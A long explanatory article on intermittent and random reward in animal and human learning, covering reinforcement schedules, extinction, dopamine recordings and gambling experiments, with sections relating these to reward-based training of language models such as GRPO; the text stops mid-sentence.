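# Intermittent and random rewards: how they shape learning and why behaviour persists without steady reinforcement

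## What are intermittent and random rewards, and how is persistence measured?

Intermittent reward is reward that follows a behaviour only some of the time. Suppose an experimenter puts two rats in separate boxes, each with a lever. One lever delivers a food pellet at every press. The other delivers a pellet at one press in four on average, with no pattern the rat could learn. After some days, the experimenter stops the food in both boxes. Both rats keep pressing for a while, then slow down and more or less stop. In many experiments, though not all, the rat rewarded for one press in four keeps going longer, even though pressing had brought it less food. Psychologists have studied this result since the 1940s. Engineers now face related questions when they train language models on rewards that are rare, mistaken or random.

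### Reinforcement, schedules and extinction

Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more likely. The idea goes back to Edward Thorndike's 1911 Law of Effect, which states that a response followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur there. Nevin and Grace (2000) defend a modern form of the law in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*. In machine learning, "reinforcement" refers to both the numerical reward and the change it causes in the learner.

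Psychologists distinguish two kinds of conditioning. In Pavlovian conditioning, one event comes to predict another, whatever the animal does. For example, if a shock follows a light, after a few pairings the animal's heart speeds up at the light alone. In operant conditioning, the outcome depends on the animal's behaviour, as with the lever. The two overlap in practice, since a box where food often arrives also predicts food.

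In continuous reinforcement, every instance of a behaviour earns a reward, while in intermittent, or partial, reinforcement only some do. The schedule is the rule that determines which instances earn one. In ratio schedules, the reward comes after a certain number of responses. In interval schedules, it comes with the first response after a certain time has passed. The required number or time can be fixed or can vary around an average.

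Extinction means both the withdrawal of reward and the decline in behaviour that follows. Mohamed, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effects of Continuous vs. Partial Reinforcement on Extinction Performance*, distinguish the procedure from the outcome. This distinction is useful because the procedure does not always produce the outcome. In an earlier experiment on which they modelled their own, adults who had earned points by pressing buttons kept pressing at steady rates through ten two-minute sessions without earning any. A decline also does not mean that the animal has lost what it learned. According to the textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction*, the response often comes back after a rest, and animals relearn it faster than they first learned it.

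The usual test therefore has two phases, acquisition with reward and extinction without it. The partial reinforcement extinction effect is a slower decline in behaviour during extinction after intermittent reinforcement than after continuous reinforcement. According to *Affective–associative two-process theory*, the effect is of interest beyond the laboratory partly because intermittent reward is the norm in natural environments.

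### Four things that "random reward" can mean

People use "random reward" for at least four different arrangements, and a finding about one may not hold for another. Two probabilities are enough to tell them apart. Let *a* be the chance of a reward when the learner performs the behaviour, and *b* the chance when it does something else. The difference, *a* − *b*, measures how much the reward depends on the behaviour.

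| Case | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reward | *p*, between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Reward with random errors | 1 − false-negative rate | false-positive rate |
| Non-contingent reward | *c* | *c* |
| Reward that has stopped | 0 | 0 |

Rats running for food are a simple example of intermittent reward. In *Individual differences in proactive interference in rats (Rattus Norvegicus)*, each rat ran from a start-box to a goal-box twice a day for ten days and found food there on about half of the runs, in an irregular order. A computer program can also be rewarded intermittently, as when it chooses among simulated slot machines, one of which gives a point on a quarter of its pulls while the others give nothing.

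Random errors in reward can be false negatives, where a correct response earns no reward, or false positives, where a wrong response earns one. For example, a monkey might have to pick the right one of two pictures while the apparatus reverses its verdict on one trial in ten, so that juice sometimes follows the wrong picture and sometimes fails to follow the right one. A program that checks a language model's answers to mathematics problems might also reverse one verdict in ten. In both examples *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1. If the only errors are false negatives, the arithmetic is the same as for intermittent reward, and only the designer's intention differs. False positives make random error a separate case because they also reward wrong behaviour. If a checker reverses a share *e* of its verdicts, *a* − *b* is 1 − 2*e*, which is 0.8 when one verdict in ten is wrong and zero when half are.

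A reward is non-contingent when it arrives regardless of what the learner does. The psychologist Hammond took rats that had already learned a response and made the outcome equally likely whether or not they responded. According to *Resistance to Extinction*, the rats stopped responding, although behaviour normally fades more slowly under this procedure than when the reward disappears. For language models, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a random reward as 1 or 0, decided by a fair coin flip that is independent of both the question and the model's response.

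When reward stops, the gap is also zero, but no reward arrives at all. Nevin (2012), in *Resistance to extinction and behavioral momentum*, therefore treats extinction as two disruptions, since the food stops and so does its link to the response. Non-contingent reward breaks only the link. B. F. Skinner, who founded the study of operant behaviour, got his first extinction curve by accident, when a pellet dispenser jammed and the rat kept pressing without food. The equivalent for a language model would be a training run that at first gives a bonus for a particular answer layout, then drops the bonus while training continues. The comparison requires training to continue, because a model in everyday use usually receives no reward but does not learn either. Its habits last because its developers have fixed its parameters, which has nothing to do with extinction.

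### Measuring persistence

The simplest way to measure persistence is to count the responses an animal makes, or the trials or minutes that pass, before it meets a criterion for having stopped, such as five minutes without a response. A second measure is the slope of the decline in response rate. A third is the response rate during extinction as a proportion of the baseline rate just before it.

Nevin and Grace prefer the logarithm of that proportion. Suppose a disturbance cuts a pigeon's pecking to 50% of baseline, and twice the disturbance cuts it to 25%. The second drop is half as large as the first on the raw scale, but the two are equal on the logarithmic scale, which is appropriate if each dose of disturbance removes the same share of the remaining pecking. Logarithms also have no lower bound, so an animal that is already responding very little does not look persistent merely because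 its response rate cannot fall much further.

These measures can rank the same animals differently. In an invented example, rat A presses 40 times a minute before extinction, and its rate then halves every ten minutes. Rat B presses 10 times a minute and keeps 70% of its rate over each ten minutes. After ten minutes, A still makes 20 presses a minute and B makes 7. A takes 30 minutes to fall to five presses a minute, while B takes about 19. A is therefore more persistent by total presses or by time to reach five presses a minute, but B is more persistent by proportion of baseline.

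Real experiments have the same problem, because different schedules produce different response rates before extinction starts. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* describes a case with mice. One group had a 24-second cue that was always followed by food, and the other had a 12-second cue that was followed by food half the time, so both groups received the same rate of reward over time spent with the cue. The first group responded more at the start of extinction, and its responding then declined but did not fall below the second group's. Extinction therefore looks faster after continuous reward if it is measured by the size of the drop, but not if it is measured by the level of responding the mice reached, and the data do not settle which interpretation is right.

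Sometimes the level of performance in extinction and the proportion of earlier performance retained support the same conclusion. *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children* reports the percentage of correct responses in children who learned a rule for a sequence of responses. With continuous reward, accuracy fell from 74.85% in acquisition to 51.31% in extinction; with partial reward, it fell from 65.69% to 58.65%. The partially rewarded children therefore kept about 89% of their earlier performance, compared with about 69% for the others. Their accuracy in extinction was also higher, so they were more persistent by both measures.

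What counts as the behaviour matters as well. Mohamed and colleagues had five adults press buttons for points on two separate visits. On one visit every press of a target button paid. On the other the target paid on a variable-interval schedule that made a reward available every ten seconds on average. Each visit had ten two-minute sessions with points and then twenty without. For each visit the experimenters averaged the proportion of baseline over the extinction sessions, and then computed

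relative resistance = log(proportion after partial reward) − log(proportion after continuous reward)

A positive number means more persistence after partial reward. When only target-button presses were counted, the number was positive for four people and near zero for the fifth. When presses of all three buttons were counted, it was positive for one person, negative for another and near zero for the other three. Participant 1 shows how the two counts can differ. When the points stopped after continuous reward, this person largely stopped pressing the target button but kept pressing, almost entirely on a button that had never earned points, and later explained that its colour was nice. Five people are too few to establish much about adults in general, but the results show how much the conclusion can depend on how the response is defined.

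Baseline rate is also a poor guide to persistence, so Nevin and Grace treat the two as separate properties of behaviour. They compare persistence to the steel inside a concrete wall, which nobody can see and which shows only under load. In an experiment they describe, children learned to relax their muscles in two situations. Relaxing earned tones and points in both, and in one the children also received free points or toys. They relaxed about equally well in both, but once all the tones and points stopped, they kept relaxing substantially longer in the situation where they had received free rewards. Nevin and Grace's behavioural momentum theory generalises from such results. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, it predicts that rewards that do not depend on a response should lower its rate but make it more persistent, so a researcher who measured only the rate would conclude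 that free rewards weaken behaviour.

### The vocabulary of machine learning

For a machine the reward is a number, *r*, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected value of an action is the average reward it would bring over many repetitions. If a pellet counts as 1, a press of the lever that pays one time in four has an expected value of 0.25. The learner does not start out with that figure and has to estimate it from experience. Write *V* for the current estimate. A standard rule for improving it, which Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues (2025), in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, trace to the psychologists Rescorla and Wagner, is

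V ← V + α(r − V)

The difference *r* − *V* is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the error added to *V*. If α is 0.2 and *V* starts at zero, the first pellet raises *V* to 0.2, the second to 0.36 and the third to 0.488, with the steps shrinking as the prediction improves. A press that brings nothing reduces *V* by a fifth. *V* climbs towards 1 on the lever that always delivers a pellet, but keeps fluctuating around 0.25 on the lever that delivers one time in four, because every outcome there is either better or worse than the average.

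*V* is an estimate of reward, and something else has to turn it into behaviour. The probabilities with which a learner chooses its actions are its policy: press with probability 0.7, say, and groom with probability 0.3. Some methods first estimate values and then derive a policy from them. A policy-gradient method changes the policy directly. The learner tries an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its parameters, θ, by

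change in θ = η × A × ∇ log π(action)

Here π(action) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, ∇ log π(action) is the direction in which to move the parameters so that this probability rises fastest, and η is a step size. *A* is the advantage, which is the reward minus a reference level called the baseline. Without a baseline, a reward of 1 would make the action more likely and a reward of 0 would change nothing. With a baseline of 0.25, a press that earns a pellet has an advantage of 0.75, and a press that earns nothing has an advantage of −0.25, which makes pressing less likely.

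For a language model, the action is a whole response. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each complete response is called a rollout. A verifier, which may be a program or another model, checks whether the rollout earns the reward, for instance by comparing its final answer with the known solution. Training on such automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Chen and colleagues point out that the reward arrives only at the end of a long rollout. In the method they study, every token in the rollout receives the same advantage, so training reinforces an unnecessary step in a correct solution as strongly as the decisive one.

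That method is group relative policy optimisation, GRPO. It samples several rollouts for the same prompt and scores each one against the others:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a group of four rollouts where only the first is correct, the mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct rollout and 0.0625 for each of the others. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433.

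| Rollout | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update makes the first response more likely and the other three less likely, and the four advantages sum to zero. The size of a response's advantage depends on the other rewards in its group. If two of the four had been correct, each correct response would have received +1, and if three had been correct, only +0.58. If all four rewards are equal, there is no difference to learn from. The formula uses only the rewards, so the advantages would be the same if the 1, 0, 0, 0 had come from coin flips, even if the first response was the worst of the four.

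## How do intermittent rewards shape behaviour while they last?

How fast an animal works for intermittent rewards depends on the rule for delivering them, called the schedule, as well as on how much reward it gets. Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner documented this in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), a long catalogue of experiments, mostly with pigeons pecking a lit disc (a "key") for grain. Four of their schedules became standard.

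| Schedule | What earns the food, for example | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every 50th peck | A pause after each delivery, then fast pecking up to the next |
| Variable ratio | A number of pecks that varies around 50 | Very fast pecking |
| Fixed interval | The first peck after 60 seconds | A pause after each delivery, then pecking at a moderate rate |
| Variable interval | The first peck after a time that varies around 60 seconds | Moderate pecking |

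On fixed schedules, the pause gets longer as the requirement grows. According to *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View* (Baum, 2025), the bird spends the pause on other activities that the food sets off. Once it starts pecking again, it pecks at a similar rate to that on the corresponding variable schedule, so the main puzzle is why rates differ between variable ratio and variable interval schedules. Baum's everyday example of a variable ratio schedule is gambling, where more play brings more wins at unpredictable moments. The example for variable interval is waiting for an email, where one can only check whether it has arrived.

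Pigeons on interval schedules keep pecking to some extent however rare the food becomes, but on ratio schedules, pecking becomes erratic and eventually stops as the required number of pecks rises. Ferster and Skinner called this ratio strain. In the data that Baum reviews, pigeons keep up their pecking on variable-ratio schedules only while it brings at least about 0.4 food deliveries a minute. A bird that slows down on a ratio schedule gets proportionally less food and so has less reason to peck, whereas a bird that slows down on an interval schedule where food is infrequent still gets most of what is available.

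### Why ratio schedules produce faster responding

A comparison of response rates on ratio and interval schedules is only fair if both deliver food equally often. Experimenters arrange this by yoking the schedules, which means they record when food arrives on the ratio schedule and make it available at the same intervals on the interval schedule.

*Preference for the interval schedule following multiple variable-ratio yoked-variable-interval schedule training* (Edmon and Grisham, 1979) compared the two schedules within individual birds. Eight pigeons alternated between a red and a green key, one on a variable-ratio schedule and the other on an interval schedule that replayed the timing of the food the bird had just earned on the ratio key. The birds collected about 98% of the food available on the interval key. In the final condition, where the ratio averaged 80 pecks, six of the eight pecked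 faster on the ratio key, at about 1.1 to 1.5 times their rate on the interval key.

The experimenters then lit both colours together for ten seconds at a time, without food, to see which the birds would choose. All six gave most of their pecks, between 60% and 73%, to the colour of the interval schedule, even though they had pecked faster on the other schedule. Edmon and Grisham suggest that the birds preferred to make fewer pecks per food delivery, but the birds with the largest differences in rate did not show reliably stronger preferences. One pigeon had earlier stopped pecking after 16 sessions at an average of 320 pecks per delivery.

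One explanation for the faster responding on ratio schedules is that interval schedules reinforce waiting. On an interval schedule, food may become available while the animal waits, so a response after a long pause is more likely to be rewarded. If a reward has a one-in-sixty chance of becoming available each second, a press has about a 1.7% chance of collecting a new one after a one-second pause and about a 15% chance after a ten-second pause. On a ratio schedule with random requirements, the chance per press is the same after any pause.

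Baum prefers an explanation based on what a change in overall rate achieves. Write *B* for pecks per minute and *R* for food deliveries per minute. The two schedules give

variable ratio: R = B / N

variable interval: R = 1 / (t + a/B)

Here *N* is the average number of pecks required, *t* is the average interval in minutes, and *a* is 1 if pecks are spread randomly and greater than 1 if they come in bouts. If *N* = 60, *t* = 1 and *a* = 1, a pigeon that goes from 60 to 120 pecks a minute doubles its food on the ratio schedule, from one delivery a minute to two. On the interval schedule, its food increases by less than 1%, from about 0.984 to 0.992 deliveries a minute.

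Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018), in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, tried to separate the two explanations. They gave one group of rats an interval schedule that kept the reward rate fixed but did not reward long pauses. A computer set the chance of reward for the next press based on the total length of the last 50 pauses between presses, so a single long pause hardly changed it. For example, if those pauses took 100 seconds in total and the target was a pellet every 30 seconds, the next press had a one-in-fifteen chance of producing one.

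The experiment had three groups of 12 rats. By the end, rats on a ratio schedule that rewarded one press in twenty earned 1.79 pellets a minute, rats on the special schedule earned 2.08, and rats on an ordinary interval schedule earned 1.62. These differences could have been due to chance, but the ordinary interval group pressed more slowly than either of the others. It was also the only group in which pauses that ended in food were longer than the average pause, by 3.3 seconds. At the end of the first phase, the ratio and special-schedule groups pressed at rates that did not differ detectably.

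This is good evidence that rewarding animals for pausing slows their responding, but this effect may not explain the whole difference in response rates. In an earlier experiment, rats pulled a chain faster on the ratio schedule than on the special schedule. Cole (1994), in *Response-rate differences in variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules*, matched an interval schedule to a variable-ratio 10 schedule in both the times between rewards and the pauses that earned them. Response rates on the matched schedule were between those on the ratio schedule and those on an ordinary yoked interval schedule, so part of the gap remained. Baum also objects that the pause explanation predicts far slower responding on interval schedules than animals show.

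### Dividing behaviour between two options

When two schedules run side by side, the animal also has to divide its time. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein gave pigeons two keys, each with its own variable-interval schedule, and found that the share of pecks on a key came close to the share of food obtained from it. This is the matching law:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

Suppose the left key makes food available once a minute on average and the right key once every three minutes. A bird that visits both often enough collects nearly 60 deliveries an hour on the left and 20 on the right, so the matching law predicts that 60/80, or 75%, of its pecks will go to the left. If it pecks 4,000 times an hour, 3,000 go left and 1,000 go right, and each key delivers food once per 50 pecks. If the bird moved all its pecks to the left, it would lose the 20 deliveries on the right and gain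 almost nothing, because 3,000 pecks an hour already collect nearly everything the left key offers.

The matching equation has a different consequence for two ratio schedules. If the left key delivers food for one peck in 20 and the right for one in 60, the bird cannot equalise the return per peck by dividing its pecks differently. The equation then holds only if the bird pecks just one key, and it earns more food by choosing the left. Matching is best established for pairs of variable-interval schedules, and researchers still argue about how far it extends beyond them.

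Baum applies a related idea to a single key, on the grounds that pecking always competes with other activities, such as grooming. His equation for the peck rate at food rate *r* is

B = K / (1 + c × r^−S)

where *K* is the peck rate if pecking took up all the available time, and *c* and *S* describe how strongly food favours pecking over its competitors. In an invented case with *K* = 100 pecks a minute, *c* = 10 and *S* = 1, ten deliveries an hour produce 50 pecks a minute, 40 produce 80, and 160 produce 94. Sixteen times as much food does not even double the pecking. The equation fits pigeons on variable-interval schedules up to roughly three to five deliveries a minute. Beyond that their peck rates start climbing again, which it does not predict.

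### Does intermittent reward slow learning?

A learner that updates its estimate by a fixed fraction of the prediction error should take longer to learn from intermittent reward. If reward follows with probability *p*, its average estimate after *n* trials is

V = p × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

Suppose the animal begins to respond once *V* reaches 0.3, with a learning rate of 0.05. It needs 7 trials if every trial is rewarded, and 18 if half are, about 9 of them with reward. An older claim in the conditioning literature is that the number of rewards needed stays the same, however many unrewarded trials come in between. Halving the probability of reward would then double the number of trials.

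Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that neither prediction held for mice. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and then received a drop of sugar water. The experimenters marked the start of learning as the trial after which a mouse began to lick at the tone, before the drop arrived. They first rewarded every trial and varied only the time between trials.

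| Gap between trials | Trials to learn | Trials × gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When trials were between half a minute and ten minutes apart, the total time mice took to learn hardly changed, although some received twenty times as many rewards in that time as others. With an hour between trials, the mice learned in even fewer trials, but they needed 3.6 rather than the 1.3 that the proportional rule predicted.

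The experimenters then kept the one-minute gap and dropped the reward from half of the trials at random. These mice learned after 45 rewards, compared with 94 for mice rewarded on every trial. The two numbers should have been about the same if learning depended on the number of rewards. The mice rewarded half the time heard the tone 87 times before they learned, which is not reliably different from 94, so leaving out half the rewards did not delay their learning. In mice rewarded on only one trial in ten, the experimenters tracked the tone's effect on dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release in response to rewards and signals of reward. The tone began to trigger dopamine release after a median of five rewards in these mice, and after four in mice rewarded on every trial with ten minutes between trials.

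Burke and colleagues tested whether several other changes that come with longer gaps could explain the fast learning. Mice with only six trials a day, still a minute apart, learned as slowly as mice with fifty a day, so having few trials a day did not explain it. Keeping mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after their trials did not speed up learning either. Playing other, unrewarded tones during ten-minute gaps did little to slow learning, which still took nine trials. Free chocolate milk during the gaps slowed learning only slightly, to 12 trials, which suggests that the time between rewards of the same kind matters most.

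Their explanation is that the brain learns backwards from the reward. At each reward, it updates an estimate of how often the tone came before it, and then converts this into an estimate of how often reward follows the tone:

P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

If a tone comes before every reward but there are twice as many tones as rewards, the result is 1 × 1/2, or 0.5. The rates of reward and tone are updated continuously, but the first term on the right changes only when a reward arrives. When rewards are rare, that term has to change more at each reward to cover the same stretch of past experience.

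This model fitted the data better than the alternatives the team tried, although it was their own earlier proposal. A standard reward-prediction model came fairly close when they scaled its learning rate by the time between rewards, but they regard that addition as ad hoc. The brain may instead replay rewarded trials during the gaps. If so, Burke and colleagues think frequent unrewarded tones should have crowded out the replays, but they concede that replaying mainly rewarded experiences would be close to their own model.

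The mouse results show that intermittent reward need not delay learning that a cue predicts reward, but they do not rule out poorer performance and may not apply to other tasks. The comparison of learning speed leaves out mice that never learned to lick at the tone, which were two of the ten given half the rewards and two of the nineteen given all of them. The half-rewarded mice that did learn also licked less than half as fast at the end of training, at 1.65 licks a second against 4.5, although the tone evoked about as much dopamine. The mice also did not have to choose between responses. In tasks with right and wrong responses, a missing reward after a correct response can mislead the learner. The children who learned a response sequence, for instance, made more mistakes during training with partial reward than with continuous reward.

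### What dopamine neurons do when reward is uncertain

Many neuroscientists think that short bursts of dopamine activity signal prediction error, and intermittent reward is a useful test because the error never goes away. In 2003 Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Wolfram Schultz published recordings from two monkeys that had learned to associate five pictures with different probabilities of juice (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). Each picture appeared for two seconds before the juice was due. The results fit this idea. The burst at the picture grew with the probability of juice, while the burst at the juice shrank and almost disappeared when juice was certain. If the juice failed to come after one of the three uncertain pictures, firing dropped below its usual level.

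Average firing also rose gradually between the picture and the moment when juice was due. The rise was largest when the probability of juice was 0.5, and there was none at 0 or 1. At 0.5, firing increased significantly in 29% of the 188 neurons, compared with 9% when juice was certain. Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz proposed that this rise signals uncertainty about the reward, and that it might help explain why gambling is attractive.

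Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, argued that the ramp could come from averaging prediction errors over many trials. Dopamine neurons fire only two to four times a second at rest, so they have much more room to speed up than to slow down. In these recordings, positive errors raised firing by about 270% and negative errors lowered it by only about 55%. Suppose that the monkey's estimate has settled at *p*. Juice then produces an error of 1 − *p*, with probability *p*, and no juice produces an error of −*p*, with probability 1 − *p*. These cancel on average. If the neurons shrink negative errors by a factor *d*, however, the average recorded response is

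p(1 − p) − d × (1 − p)p = (1 − d) × p(1 − p)

With *d* = 1/6, which Niv and colleagues used in their simulations, this gives 0.21 at *p* = 0.5, 0.16 at 0.25 or 0.75, and zero at 0 or 1. An average of ordinary prediction errors can therefore look like a measure of uncertainty.

That accounts for activity at the time of the juice. Niv and colleagues explained the ramp before it using temporal-difference models, which update each moment's prediction from the prediction at the next moment. In some of these models, an error at the juice reappears slightly earlier on each following trial until it reaches the picture. A single trial would show scattered rises and dips, and the smooth upward slope would appear only in the average over trials. They also noted that the ramp was small or absent when the picture disappeared well before the juice was due. The monkeys should have been at least as uncertain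 then, but learning is slower with such a gap, and in their model slow learning flattens the ramp.

Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2005), in *Evidence that the delay-period activity of dopamine neurons corresponds to reward uncertainty*, replied with a further analysis. If the ramp consisted of errors left over from earlier trials, its final part should be higher when the same picture had brought juice the last time it appeared. They found no significant difference in 51 of 54 neurons. They also reported that the ramp grew with the difference between two equally likely amounts of juice, while the response to the juice stayed the same. The model of Niv and colleagues predicts that the ramp and the response should change together.

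The previous trial's lack of effect is strong evidence against the averaging explanation, at least in the form Niv and colleagues gave it. They would have preferred to test it by recording many neurons at once and looking for a ramp within a single trial. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) suggests that uncertainty doesn't fully explain the ramps either. Mice ran down a virtual hallway for sugar water, and their dopamine ramped up when the gaps between runs were short but not when they were long, even though the task in the hallway was the same.

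The experiments of Burke and colleagues also raise doubts about whether dopamine bursts signal prediction error. If dopamine does signal it, a missing reward should cause a dip by the time the tone evokes a response, because both depend on the animal's expectation. In mice rewarded on half the trials, the response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip appeared only after about 107. Standard prediction-error models do not predict this delay, though modified ones may account for it.

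### Rewards that arrive whatever the animal does

The rats in Hammond's experiment gave up a learned response when food became equally likely without it. B. F. Skinner had earlier described an apparently opposite result in *"Superstition" in the pigeon* (1948). He put hungry pigeons in a cage where a food hopper appeared at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six of the eight developed distinct routines. One turned anticlockwise between deliveries, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

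Skinner's explanation was accidental reinforcement. If a bird happens to be turning when food arrives, it turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when food next arrives. This can happen even if turning doesn't cause the food, and a policy-gradient learner can strengthen an action by accident in much the same way. For the explanation to hold, the bird must do more of whatever it was doing just before the food arrived.

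John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded what the pigeons did second by second. Early in the interval between feedings, the birds did various things, such as turning or moving along a wall, which they called interim activities. Towards the end of the interval, most birds settled into pecking, the terminal response, whether or not the food depended on a peck. The way pecking developed was especially hard to reconcile with Skinner's explanation. In early sessions, the birds usually had their heads in the feeder opening when food arrived. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened that habit, but pecking replaced it.

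Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that regular feeding brings out behaviour pigeons are already disposed to show, with food-related actions when food is due soon and other activities when it is not. Baum, in the same tradition, holds that food induces whole patterns of activity, including some that never produce food. On this view, Skinner's turning bird may have been filling the time between meals, and could have kept turning without ever being reinforced for it.

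## Does behaviour last longer after intermittent reward?

Behaviour usually does last longer after intermittent reward than after steady reward when separate groups of learners receive each kind. The American psychologist Lloyd Humphreys published the founding experiment in 1939. He showed volunteers a light, followed by a puff of air to the eye, until many blinked at the light before the puff arrived. One group had 96 trials with a puff every time, a second had 96 trials with a puff on a random half, and a third had 48 trials with a puff every time, so it received as many puffs as the second. Leaving out half the puffs did little to slow learning. When Humphreys then stopped the puffs, the second group kept blinking at the light for longer than the other two.

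Rats show the same pattern. In 1945 Mowrer and Jones trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. One group got a pellet after every press, and others after every second, third or fourth press. Once the pellets stopped, the rats rewarded for every press made about another 130 presses, and those rewarded for every fourth press made about 270. Mowrer and Jones doubted that the rats rewarded for every fourth press were really more persistent. If the four presses that used to earn a pellet count as one unit of work, those rats gave up after fewer than 70 unrewarded units, compared with about 130 for the rats rewarded for every press. Nevin later made a similar count of the rewards that animals miss before they stop, and also concluded that richer reward makes the response stronger.

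The effect was well established by the 1960s, though only for some kinds of learning. Hilton (1967) described it as frequent and easy to replicate in animals that had to act to get their reward. Researchers who tried Pavlovian conditioning with animals had great difficulty finding a reliable effect, even though Humphreys had used a Pavlovian procedure with people.

### Slot machines

Slot machines suit a test of the effect in people, because most plays lose and many players carry on. In the 1950s Lewis and Duncan let people play a machine that paid out some of the time and then stopped paying. The lower the chance of winning had been, the longer people kept playing. Van Fleet (1963) found the same relationship in two experiments where people pulled a lever.

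James, O'Malley and Tunney (2016), in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, repeated the test with a simulated machine and 122 people. On each trial a player could bet 3 pence or skip. Three matching symbols won between 10 and 30 pence, with an average of 20. Some players won on 70% of their bets and others on 30%, with a pause of either three or ten seconds between trials. Once a player had £10, the machine paid nothing for 50 trials, without warning.

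Players made far more bets during those 50 trials if they had won less often before. With ten-second pauses, James and colleagues' regression model implies about 26 bets for a typical player on the 30% schedule and about 6 for one on the 70% schedule. With three-second pauses, the figures are about 19 and 8. More impulsive players also kept betting for longer.

The design may exaggerate the difference. James and colleagues left out three players on the 30% schedule who had stopped almost as soon as they reached £10, because they had treated that sum as their goal. Everyone also had to reach £10 before the wins stopped, which should take about 76 bets at a 70% win rate and about 256 at 30%. The players on the 30% schedule, who persisted longer, had therefore also had over three times as much practice at betting.

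Other features of gambling have given less consistent results. An earlier experiment suggested that near misses, such as two matching symbols out of three, make people play longer after the wins stop, but *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* failed to reproduce this. Its third experiment also raised doubts about whether persistence in extinction reliably shows what players find rewarding, since symbols on the reels might make someone choose a machine or bet more without making them play longer.

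### When the same learner has both schedules

All of these experiments compared separate groups. When one animal or person experiences both schedules, each with its own signal, the effect sometimes reverses, and behaviour lasts longer during the signal for continuous or more frequent reward. *Affective–associative two-process theory* compares two experiments with similar designs but opposite results.

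In the first, Kruse and Overmier played rats a clicking sound or a tone, and three seconds later gave them a choice of two levers. The correct lever depended on the sound. Ten correct presses in a row always earned food after one sound, but only half the time after the other. When the food stopped, the rats kept responding correctly for longer after the sound that had led to food half the time.

In Svartdal's experiment, a computer showed people a sequence of two button presses, and they had to work out that the correct response was the opposite sequence. The screen also showed one of two colours. The computer confirmed 80% of correct responses with one colour and 40% with the other. When the confirmations stopped, people gave up the rule sooner with the 40% colour. But when Svartdal gave separate groups only one rate each, he found the usual effect, with more persistence at the lower rate.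 He suggested that when two schedules alternate, frequent reward on one reduces persistence on the other, while infrequent reward increases it, but he did not explain how.

*Affective–associative two-process theory* proposes that a learner comes to expect missing rewards as well as rewards, and that this expectation can itself prompt a response. In the rat experiment, only the half-rewarded sound made the animals expect no food during training, so the expectation became linked to that sound's lever. When food stopped altogether, both sounds began to produce this expectation, so the rats tended to choose that lever after either sound. This was correct for the half-rewarded sound and wrong for the other. In Svartdal's experiment, both colours required the same response, so the expectation could not favour one colour in this way.

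A computer simulation based on this idea reproduced both results, although its designers built it with these two experiments in mind. If the idea is right, some of the rats' apparent persistence was just a growing preference for one lever.

### The cost during training

Intermittent reward has also reduced performance in the workplace, according to several field studies cited in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (Hochman and Erev, 2013). Yukl, Latham and Pursell, for example, found in 1976 that tree planters were less productive on an intermittent schedule than on a continuous one. Some studies found a disadvantage even when intermittent rewards paid more on average. These studies measured overall performance, so they don't contradict the laboratory results for extinction. But they raise the question of whether any gain in persistence makes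 up for the lower performance while rewards continue.

Hochman and Erev designed an experiment to measure both. They had 24 students choose between two unmarked buttons 200 times, for points worth a little money. One button always paid 8 points. For the first 100 choices, the other button paid some students 9 points every time and the rest either 17 or 1 with equal probability, which also averages 9. For the last 100 choices, it paid everyone only 1 point each time. After each choice, the students saw what both buttons had paid.

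During training, students with the steady payoff chose the better button 92% of the time, compared with 68% for students with the varying payoff. In extinction, after the button's payoff fell to 1 point, the steady-payoff group chose it 3% of the time and the varying-payoff group 6%. Varying the payoff therefore lowered choice of the button by 24 percentage points in training and raised it by only 3 in extinction.

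In a second experiment, with 49 other students, the fixed alternative button gave fewer points than before, 5 for some students and 2 for others. The table shows how often students in both experiments chose the varying or steady button over all 200 trials.

| Payoff of the other button | Steady payoff (9) | Varying payoff (17 or 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 48% | 36% |
| 5 points | 50% | 34% |
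| 2 points | 51% | 58% |

Intermittent reward therefore increased the behaviour overall only when the alternative was poor. The same pattern appeared in another experiment, in which the button had a 5% chance of switching between its good and bad phases after each trial.

Hochman and Erev explain these results with a contingent-sampling model. It assumes that people look back to earlier occasions when the recent outcomes were the same as now, and choose the option that did better on average on those occasions. Suppose a student compares only the last two outcomes, and the varying button has so far paid

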